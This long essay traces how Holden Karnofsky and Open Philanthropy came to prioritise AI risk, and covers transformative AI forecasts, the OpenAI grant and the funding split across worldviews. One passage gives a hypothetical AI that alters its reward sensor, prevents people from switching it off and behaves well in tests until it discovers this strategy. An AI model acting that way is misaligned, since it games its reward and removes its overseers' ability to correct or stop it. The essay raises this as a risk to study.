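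Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly took no interest in MIRI's questions, or feared looking unserious, but did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. GiveWell Labs began a short investigation in January 2014. That June, Karnofsky wrote that his best guess was that action might well be useful and was not happening. If this was right, he hoped to make AI a priority. He was therefore already leaning towards AI a month before he published "The Moral Value of the Far Future".

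The same year, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a very intelligent machine with the wrong goals could destroy humanity. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore it or attack it, because its message was so close to MIRI's. Instead it got a good deal of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not see any AI researchers use his own argument about tools and agents.

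He was also losing confidence in that argument himself. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, produced systems whose workings were very hard to inspect.

The Open Philanthropy Project paused its investigation to wait for a January 2015 conference on AI in Puerto Rico, held by the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group concerned with existential risk. What Karnofsky heard from the conference convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. Later that year, the staff set out their conclusions in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They had interviewed senior computer scientists and read the critics of *Superintelligence*, whom they found largely unconvincing. They favoured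 preparing, given the extreme uncertainty, plausible risks and "extremely large potential stakes".

The staff also drew on an open letter about AI research that many prominent scientists had signed after the conference. If the signatories meant to support work on keeping control of advanced AI, that was a reason to take the danger seriously. If they did not, the staff were still concerned, because signing without comment suggested that the signatories had not thought about it. The letter is weak evidence if both readings lead to the same conclusion. The failed search for good objections is better evidence, because the staff could have found some. But it does not show whether money would help, and the staff acknowledged that people working closer to the time might make early efforts redundant.

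Open Philanthropy named AI a priority within its work on global catastrophic risks in March 2015. Its first chance to fund work on the problem came through the Future of Life Institute, to which Elon Musk had given $10 million for research. The institute planned to award about $6 million in the first round, but received nearly 300 applications asking for about $100 million. Open Philanthropy decided that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded and added $1,186,000 in August 2015. The programme paid for 37 projects, including one at MIRI. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the research might prove useless, but they also wanted academics to have a good experience of applying, so that more of them would work on AI safety.

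### The forecast of transformative AI

Karnofsky announced in May 2016 that AI would be a major priority that year. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, which an AI could meet in any of three ways:

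- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that becomes the main cause of such a change.
- It could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment or most wages in 2016, unaided and at a similar cost.
- It could itself be the main cause of such a change, for example as a technology for surveillance or war.

He put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He held this view with "moderate robustness", meaning he was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also give at least 10%. He was highly confident that it would give at least 1%.

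Surveys of researchers also supported this view. In the survey Karnofsky considered most useful, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that by 2024 machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. He did not rely much on the surveys because he thought most answers were off the cuff.

Karnofsky put more weight on long discussions with Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young AI researchers who were also his friends. With three others, they listed the main things AI could not yet do. It was not clear that the list was very long, or that any item on it would require many breakthroughs or decades of trial and error. Together, their judgements implied a probability of at least 10%. Karnofsky acknowledged that they were not a representative group and that outsiders could not check the conversations.

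Karnofsky had to explain how relying on his 10% estimate differed from Pascal's mugging. He had always objected to the argument that a probability must be reasonably high because no one can prove it is low. He argued that his investigation could have lowered the estimate, for instance if the list of problems had been longer or his advisers more doubtful. He also said he could distinguish 10% from lower probabilities, and gave a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

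This is a good answer to the charge that he picked a number out of ignorance. But he also defended the estimate by saying he could find no solid justification for going below 10%, which comes close to the reasoning he rejected. The forecast depended heavily on the judgement of a few advisers.

Just over half of the 20 years has passed, and the forecast looks cautious. Karnofsky had named unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data, as a problem that might slow progress dramatically, but large language models have since acquired most of their knowledge by predicting unlabelled text.

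AI has not clearly met his definition, since people still direct much of its work and it cannot do most jobs unaided. One outcome also cannot show whether 10% was the right figure in 2016. Karnofsky later told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI would more likely than not be able to do all the key tasks that advance science and technology this century.

### The case for making AI a priority

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky used the forecast as part of a longer argument based on Open Philanthropy's three criteria for comparing causes: importance, neglectedness and tractability.

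**Importance.** Karnofsky expected AI to do much more good than harm. He worried most that dictators or terrorists would misuse transformative AI, or that a system would cause a global catastrophe by pursuing a goal its designers had specified badly. He thought such an accident was fairly unlikely because people would take precautions, but the potential harm was so great that the risk could still matter a lot. He could think of nothing else as likely to change the world as much in the same period, with as large a gap between the best and worst outcomes.

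He illustrated the danger of accidents with a system that learns to play video games by maximising its score. A more capable system in the real world might discover that it could get the highest reward by altering the sensor that reports its reward and then preventing anyone from switching it off. It might behave well in every test because it had not yet learned enough to find this strategy.

Karnofsky saw AI risk as neglected. AI research had plenty of money, but only a few organisations worked mainly on its risks, and their staff had little contact with mainstream researchers. Elon Musk was now concentrating on OpenAI, a non-profit AI laboratory founded in 2015, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

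**Tractability** had long been his biggest reservation. He had thought that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would be useless. The 20-year forecast weakened this objection, and his conversations with researchers convinced him that there were already useful problems to work on. Even if that research led nowhere, paying for it would increase the number of capable people working on AI risk.

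Karnofsky tested the argument on AI researchers whom the staff did not know well, and made a special effort to find critics. By the time he wrote, the staff had requested 35 conversations and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers in industry. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks. This fits his view that the experts were not hiding good counterarguments. But a few prominent researchers who were probably very sceptical declined to talk, so he may not have heard from the people most able to change his mind.

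Prioritising AI risk mainly meant committing senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Few grants were ready to make, and Karnofsky was not sure the staff would find any large ones that year. He planned to review the decision after about a year.

He also listed reservations. His forecast was open to dispute, and his advisers and the effective altruism community might be an echo chamber. Publicity could lead to exaggerated media stories and premature regulation. The AI laboratories might do all the necessary work themselves, catastrophic accidents might prove easy to prevent, or planning so far ahead might be futile. He decided that a funder in Open Philanthropy's position should be willing to take such a risk.

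### The OpenAI grant

The largest early result of this decision was a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years, about 25 times what Open Philanthropy had given to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed a broader partnership. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, and he and one other member were to oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected to gain more from the partnership than from the research the money would pay for.

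The staff thought AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations working only on safety. They also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so they wanted to be able to react to whatever happened. Karnofsky still distrusted detailed plans for the distant future, as he had in 2014, but he was now prepared to spend much more on a speculative cause.

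The grant also made the echo chamber a more pressing concern. Amodei, who had helped assess the Future of Life Institute's applications and contributed to the 20-year forecast, now worked at OpenAI. He and Christiano, another OpenAI researcher, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, which lets readers allow for possible bias but does not provide the independent advice Karnofsky had wanted.

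In October 2017 Open Philanthropy also gave general support to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky had criticised in 2012. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant of $3.75 million over three years.

### What had changed since 2014

In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), Karnofsky described how he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. Two of his changes of mind concerned experts and the effective altruism community. The third concerned feedback, which he had long thought almost essential to doing good.

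Karnofsky no longer assumed that experts had good reasons for being unconcerned. He now thought that no academic field had real expertise in the risks of advanced AI, because those risks combined technical and social questions and did not bear on any immediate problem. He was very surprised that society had paid so little attention to something so important. His new view of expertise weakened his 2014 argument that civilisation as a whole looks after the far future better than individual minds do. But that argument had mostly concerned the unforeseen benefits of ordinary work, which could be real even if society is bad at noticing distant dangers.

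Karnofsky had also come to trust the effective altruism community more. He used to think its members drew extraordinary conclusions from a little simple logic, and his main example was Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", an essay of about five pages. By 2016 he had found that leading people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute usually argued that the scenarios they feared had a probability of at least 1% or 10%. Shulman's wide and critical reading particularly impressed him. Open Philanthropy's own research had led it to other causes the community favoured, such as farm animal welfare and preparing for pandemics.

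If a small group had spotted a major risk by reasoning about it, that was further evidence against relying on civilisation as a whole. It was also a possible success for the speculative approach, which had a poor track record, though Karnofsky admitted that nobody yet knew whether the early work on AI would prove worthwhile.

These changes of mind influenced one another, as Karnofsky acknowledged. The community's early concern about AI raised his opinion of the community, which made him readier to believe its arguments about AI. Cluster thinking works best when separate perspectives agree, but here each of two perspectives had partly produced the other. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had played only a minor part, although he now shared a house with Beckstead.

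He had also relaxed his demand for feedback. In 2014 he favoured work with visible results, partly because speculation about the far future had a poor record. He now gave more weight to a review of 100 claimed successes in philanthropy, many of which had achieved roughly what their funders intended with less feedback than he would have expected. Bell Labs and the US defence research agency DARPA had produced great value by pursuing long-term results with little competition. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had used simple logic to defend equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery long before most people accepted them.

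This history weakened the arguments from feedback and from the track record. The survey was informal, since Karnofsky had not kept good records of his reading. People also remember successful visionaries better than failed ones, but he thought this bias could not explain all the cases. He still considered feedback very valuable and thought that many effective altruists undervalued it.

None of these changes affected his fourth argument, that richer and better-educated people are more able to deal with catastrophes. He still believed that economic and technological progress is generally good, and he worried that early regulation would slow AI down. He also still thought that people who care about future generations could rationally give to GiveWell's top charities.

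### How much the far future contributed

By 2016, Karnofsky thought that a simple argument with surprising implications and no clear flaws deserved serious attention until someone found one. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" fits this description well, and Karnofsky had said in 2014 that he saw no obvious flaw in it. But his examples in 2016 were Bentham's views, AI risk, immigration and land use, and he did not say that he now gave Bostrom's argument more weight.

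Karnofsky based his case for prioritising AI risk on the size and nearness of the change that AI might bring, without counting future people. He compared transformative AI with causes in US policy, where he had considered benefits worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He thought the stakes with AI were so much higher that they more than made up for transformative AI having a probability of only 10%.

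Karnofsky would still have made AI a focus area if transformative AI had almost no chance of arriving within 20 years, but a less important one. By Bostrom's reasoning, a catastrophe in 2080 would be almost as bad as one in 2030, because nearly all the value at stake lies much later. Someone who accepted this reasoning could still care how soon transformative AI might arrive, because that affects how soon the work has to start. Karnofsky gave a reason of this kind, which was that philanthropy often takes decades to produce results.

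Concern for future generations had some influence. Karnofsky mentioned that the misuse of AI could have permanent effects, and he had said in 2014 that concern for the far future made him more interested in catastrophic risks in general. That concern helps explain why Open Philanthropy was looking at AI at all. But he already held it by 2014, so it does not explain why AI became a much higher priority between 2014 and 2016. His view of the experts, the timing and the chances of doing useful work changed in those two years.

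A rough calculation shows how much the OpenAI grant would have had to reduce AI risk to help people alive at the time as much as spending the money on bed nets. Suppose there was a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and a 1% chance that it would then kill all 7.4 billion people alive in 2016. The expected loss is 7.4 million lives. At $4,000 per life saved, $30 million spent on bed nets saves 7,500 people, so the grant would do as much good if it removed about a thousandth of the risk. Karnofsky did not publish a figure for the chance of extinction, and nobody could have measured the grant's effect on the risk.

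If preventing extinction is worth as much as saving five times the present population, as he had once suggested, the grant would need to remove only one part in 5,000 of the risk. With 10¹⁴ future people, one part in 13 million would be enough. AI was therefore a promising cause even without counting the far future, but counting it greatly increased how much money the cause could justify.

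## Dividing the money between worldviews, 2016 to 2026

By late 2016 Open Philanthropy was paying for bed nets, AI safety research and campaigns against cages for hens, and had no agreed way to compare them. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. A worldview can combine beliefs about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty. Open Philanthropy's policy was to allocate substantial money to each worldview it found highly plausible, though not necessarily in equal amounts.

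Karnofsky began with the case against this policy. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If leaving the cage makes two years of each hen's life 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. The campaigns are 10,000 times as good as the foundation's bed nets if a hen-year counts as much as a human year, 100 times as good if it counts for a hundredth as much, and worthless if hens do not count. The two causes are roughly equal only if the value of a hen-year falls within a narrow range, so one is probably far better than the other. A philanthropist also has less reason than an investor to hedge, because doing no good would not bankrupt the philanthropist.

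Karnofsky thought diversification made sense anyway under two conditions, deep uncertainty and strongly diminishing returns. He could imagine any of several worldviews seeming best after more thought, partly because each had intelligent critics who knew the arguments for it. He also guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year would cover the best opportunities in a field such as AI risk, and that spending ten times as much would do only about twice as much good.

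### Ten worldviews

Karnofsky gave an example with ten worldviews in the footnotes to *Worldview diversification*. A fixed sum does 5 units of good when spent on the best worldview and 1 unit when spent on any of the other nine. Dividing ten such sums equally produces 5 + 9 = 14 units. Spending all ten on the best worldview produces only 10 units, twice what a single sum produces there.

If the best worldview is r times as good as each of the others, an equal split yields r + 9 and concentration yields 2r. The two yields are equal when r is 9.

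| How good the best worldview is, compared with each of the others | All the money on the best | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 | 10 |
| 5 times | 10 | 14 |
| 9 times | 18 | 18 |
| 100 times | 200 | 109 |

A funder can also choose something in between. If ten times the money always does twice the good, the best division in Karnofsky's example gives about 53% to the leading worldview and about 5% to each of the others, for a total of 15.7 units. If the leading worldview is 100 times as good as each of the others, its share rises to about 99%.

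The argument therefore works only if the worldviews have similar expected value, as Karnofsky acknowledged. He said he tended to see the plausible ones as "in the same ballpark", for reasons related to cluster thinking. The argument depends mostly on that judgement, since his own figures for hens and bed nets could differ by a factor of 10,000, and Bostrom's figures for the far future differ from those for present concerns by much more. Some people had told him that the far future should come first even if there was a 99% chance that the arguments for it were misguided. Karnofsky objected that people who reason like this leave themselves no realistic chance of changing their minds.

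Spreading the money can look even better if the estimates are wrong. In a second footnote, Karnofsky supposed that one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which ones. An equal split is certain to include the 1,000-unit worldview, and produces at least 1,008 units. Putting all the money into one worldview has a 10% chance of picking it, and produces about 208 units on average.

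Karnofsky also gave an argument that does not require a common unit. Suppose the worldviews belong to people with permanently different values, who negotiate before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the money will support everyone's causes up to the point of diminishing returns. With ten equally good causes, the rich person achieves 1 unit for their own cause instead of 2, and everyone else gets 1 unit instead of nothing. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of being rich can expect 0.2 units without the agreement and 1 with it. Karnofsky called this a veil of ignorance, after a similar device used by the philosopher John Rawls.

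Diversification also had practical benefits. Staff with experience in several causes could expand any of them if Open Philanthropy changed its mind, and could advise donors with different values. A funder backing ten long shots can also hope for some visible successes, which would help it judge its methods. Karnofsky did not recommend diversification to someone giving $100,000 a year, who would not run into diminishing returns.

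### The 2018 update

In January 2018 Karnofsky wrote an update for Open Philanthropy on how it expected to divide its money. He quoted the idea from "The Moral Value of the Far Future" that most of the people we can help have not been born yet, and said he now gave this view "substantially more weight".

One reason was that the people who seemed to him most knowledgeable and thoughtful about effective altruism disproportionately favoured the view. He had also come to believe there was an "easily over 10%" chance that a civilisation which survived the next few hundred years would become extremely large, overwhelmingly good and much harder to destroy. He now knew of important and neglected work that could improve the long-term future, most of it on catastrophic risks.

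His remaining reason concerned the value of creating people. Karnofsky still felt intuitively that improving the lives of people who will exist anyway matters far more than making it more likely that many happy people will exist later. But he again saw a chance "easily over 10%" that he would come to believe preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times what a count of present lives implies. Simply multiplying a 10% chance by a trillion gives a factor of a hundred billion. In 2014 he had suggested valuing the prevention of extinction at about five times the present population.

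The update distinguished "long-termist" from "near-termist" views. A long-termist judges grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-term future. A near-termist might count only benefits that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years, or might count future generations up to a limit of perhaps 10 to 100 times today's population. Karnofsky's 2014 figure would fall within that limit.

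### Why he refused a common scale

If Karnofsky had ranked every grant by expected value, nearly all the money would have gone to long-termist work because of the trillion figure. He gave four reasons for refusing to rank grants this way.

The first was that the result can depend on the choice of unit. Karnofsky explained this with chickens and thought much the same applied to future people. Suppose there is a 10% chance that preventing extinction is worth a trillion times as much as the present lives it saves, and a 90% chance that it is worth only those lives. Measured in present lives, its average value is about 100 billion times that of the lives alone. If the unit is instead the value of preventing extinction, the present lives are worth 1 unit on the second view and almost nothing on the first. Their average value is 0.9, so preventing extinction is only about 1.1 times as valuable.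 For chickens, Karnofsky found one unit more natural than the other, but he knew of no clear principle for choosing.

Second, many people reject long-termism because they distrust radical conclusions based on speculation about the distant future. A calculation dominated by a speculative number can't fairly test that distrust, because it relies on the method in dispute. Third, Open Philanthropy would have ended up with causes whose results it could hardly ever observe, which would have made it hard to learn or build a track record.

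Finally, Karnofsky thought a funder should take an exceptional opportunity under one worldview if it means giving up only an ordinary amount of good under another. In his example, campaigns for hens do as much good per dollar as 5 human life-years, while GiveWell's charities achieve one life-year for every $500. Then someone finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve two million life-years for $1 million. Per dollar, the treatment would do about a thousand times as much good as the usual options for helping people, but less than half as much as the campaigns. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it.

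Karnofsky proposed dividing the capital into "buckets", each with its own way of judging grants. The size of a bucket would depend partly on how plausible its worldview was and how much was at stake if it was right. It could also depend on deals that holders of different worldviews might make. For instance, long-termists might get more money if the risk of civilisation's permanent collapse proved unexpectedly high, and near-termists more if it proved low. Staff would record their judgements, and the funders of Good Ventures would decide.

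Karnofsky expected long-termist buckets to receive at least 50% of all available capital. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. He also expected to recommend at least $50 million a year for policy work and at least $50 million a year for scientific research, some of which could overlap with the other buckets. Work on farm animals would get a substantial amount, which he had not yet decided.

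The 10% for straightforward charity did not follow from any of the worldviews. Karnofsky said he would trust a funder more if it made a costly and unambiguous effort to help the less fortunate, and that he would once have distrusted one that did not. Other board members worried that they might deceive themselves if all their work was ambitious and speculative. The 10% was a minimum, and it led to a gift of $75 million to GiveWell's top charities for 2017.

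In 2018, Karnofsky also argued that if Open Philanthropy was right about transformative AI, the present offered unusually good opportunities to influence the long-term future, which was a reason to give long-termism more money. The AI forecast and the far-future view supported each other. Karnofsky recommended the large allocation though he remained sceptical of the moral theory that best supported it.

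### Criticism of the buckets

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out that fixed budgets can waste money by everyone's standards. Suppose an extra $1 million would buy 10 units of animal welfare or 5 of human health this year, and the figures are reversed next year. A funder who moves $1 million from health to animals this year, and moves it back next year, gains 5 units of each. A funder who keeps both budgets constant forgoes these gains and implicitly values animals differently from one year to the next.

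The objection works against the simple version named in the title. Karnofsky's deals between worldviews were meant to allow such transfers, and Sempere considered alternatives that included a "moral parliament" whose members trade funding. But in 2018 Karnofsky admitted that he was unsure how to identify the right deals in practice. Open Philanthropy also wanted stable budgets so that its specialists could plan, which meant accepting some loss of this kind.

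Others have complained that the policy lacks a rigorous philosophical basis. Alexander Berger, who later became Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said in an interview quoted in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* that he trusts philosophy "a little bit less" and does not consider this a devastating objection. His answer explains why the policy survived, but a critic cannot use it to judge whether 50% is a better figure than 20% or 90%.

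*Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving's current explanation, concedes more. Its main argument is now that some moral views have no common scale, a claim the staff call controversial. They accept that they will fail to maximise impact by any single standard. The argument from diminishing returns comes second, and they agree that it is weaker when one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger. This order is more defensible, because the ten-worldviews example could never have justified spending on bed nets to someone who accepted the trillion figure.

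### From longtermism to catastrophic risks

In 2021 Open Philanthropy divided its leadership as well as its capital, when Berger joined Karnofsky as co-chief executive. Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that he would keep AI, biosecurity and efforts to recruit people to safeguard the long-run future, while Berger would take global health, farm animals, scientific research and criminal justice reform. They renamed Berger's side "Global Health and Wellbeing" because "near-termism" wrongly suggested that its staff did not value future generations. Karnofsky described the difference between the two sides largely as one of evidence. Berger's team could expect recognisable results within about ten years, whereas some of the longtermists' main assumptions might stay unclear for decades.

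In the same year Karnofsky published the blog series "The Most Important Century". He argued that AI able to automate scientific research could speed up progress so much that people alive today might help decide what kind of civilisation spreads through the galaxy. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about two-thirds by 2100.

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing on poverty helped to inspire effective altruism, responded to this kind of thinking in his 2021 column "The Hinge of History". He feared that people who see everything in terms of extinction will think present suffering hardly matters, and may excuse almost anything that improves humanity's odds. He recommended reducing the risk in ways that also help people now and in the near future. He thought helping people out of poverty and into education was about as likely as anything to improve a decisive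 century, and would still be worthwhile if the century turned out to be ordinary. Karnofsky had defended doing tangible good on similar grounds in 2014. By 2021 he had much more faith in direct work on AI, though Open Philanthropy's separate budgets ensured that some of the money still went to relieving present suffering.

The word "longtermism" then became less prominent. By late 2023 an Open Philanthropy newsletter was advertising jobs in its "Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio", and the team once called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" became "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Coefficient Giving now lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The staff describe the catastrophic risk worldview as preventing events that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently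 curtail humanity's potential. The phrase about humanity's potential resembles Bostrom's language, but a donor can want to prevent extraordinary harm without having any view about people who might live in a million years.

Karnofsky stepped down as co-chief executive in July 2023 to work only on AI, and Berger became sole chief executive. In April 2024 Karnofsky left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. In *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, Berger (2024) credited him with changing his mind and leading the organisation to put substantially more weight on catastrophic risks.

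Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where he helps design the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models, according to Harvard's *Holden Karnofsky*. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped several commitments from the policy, including one against proceeding when that would be dangerous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky had argued for the change and considered the strategy of specific commitments a mistake. In his own post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky said he expected some people to be upset and noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise its rules.

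Karnofsky's view of AI safety work has also changed. He told Wiblin in an interview that people with almost any skills could now probably find a way to help. Wiblin said that in earlier years the work was mostly theoretical and offered little feedback. If they are right, someone who shares Karnofsky's 2014 preference for work with visible results now has less reason to avoid the field.

Berger's own change of mind had little to do with arguments about the far future. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he recalled doubting at first that work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. For several years he had half expected AI progress to slow down, but it did not, and he now regarded continued rapid progress as the default.

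### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, having helped Good Ventures give away more than $4 billion. Its programmes became funds that other donors could join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The AI fund is called Navigating Transformative AI, a name the programme had already adopted in place of "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

The organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the 2024 total. Technical AI safety research received $157 million, up from $46 million. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants to improve the lives of people and farm animals. If that figure and the $1 billion count grants in the same way, roughly 60% was left for the other main portfolio, catastrophic risks. That fits Karnofsky's 2018 expectation of at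 least half, although his figure was a share of all the capital over many years and part of the 2025 money came from other donors.

Straightforward charity also stayed close to its intended share at first. In December 2025 the organisation set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, which it expected to be a little over 10% of the year's giving. Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the work on global health and wellbeing, explained the decision in Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025). They relied mainly on comparing the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants with that of their own. Berger thought worldview diversification was a further reason to give, while Reid thought the comparison already accounted for it.

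Seven months later they raised the sum to $1 billion. If the rest of the 2026 plan stayed the same, GiveWell's share would rise to about 40%, and catastrophic risks could easily fall below half of the year's total. This is consistent with the 2018 plan, which set 10% as a minimum. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as a "one-off surge". The main reason was that Berger and Reid expected much more money for global health in later years, from Good Ventures and others, so it made sense to fund good opportunities before they became scarcer and to help charities grow in time to use the money.

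AI was a secondary reason to spend a fixed global health budget soon. If people handle transformative AI safely, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries need far less aid, so money spent before then would do more good. In 2014 Karnofsky had presented bed nets as a reasonable choice for a donor who could not predict the future, but the case for buying them faster now rested partly on such a prediction.

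Much of the expected money also depends on AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next wave of AI safety funding to two stock-market listings. In October 2026 the organisation promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to the Against Malaria Foundation. Anthropic went public the next month. Moskovitz was one of its earliest investors, and Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quoted a New York Times report that put the expected value of his stake in the billions. Moskovitz had said publicly that he feared Anthropic and AI in general were advancing too quickly for society to control.
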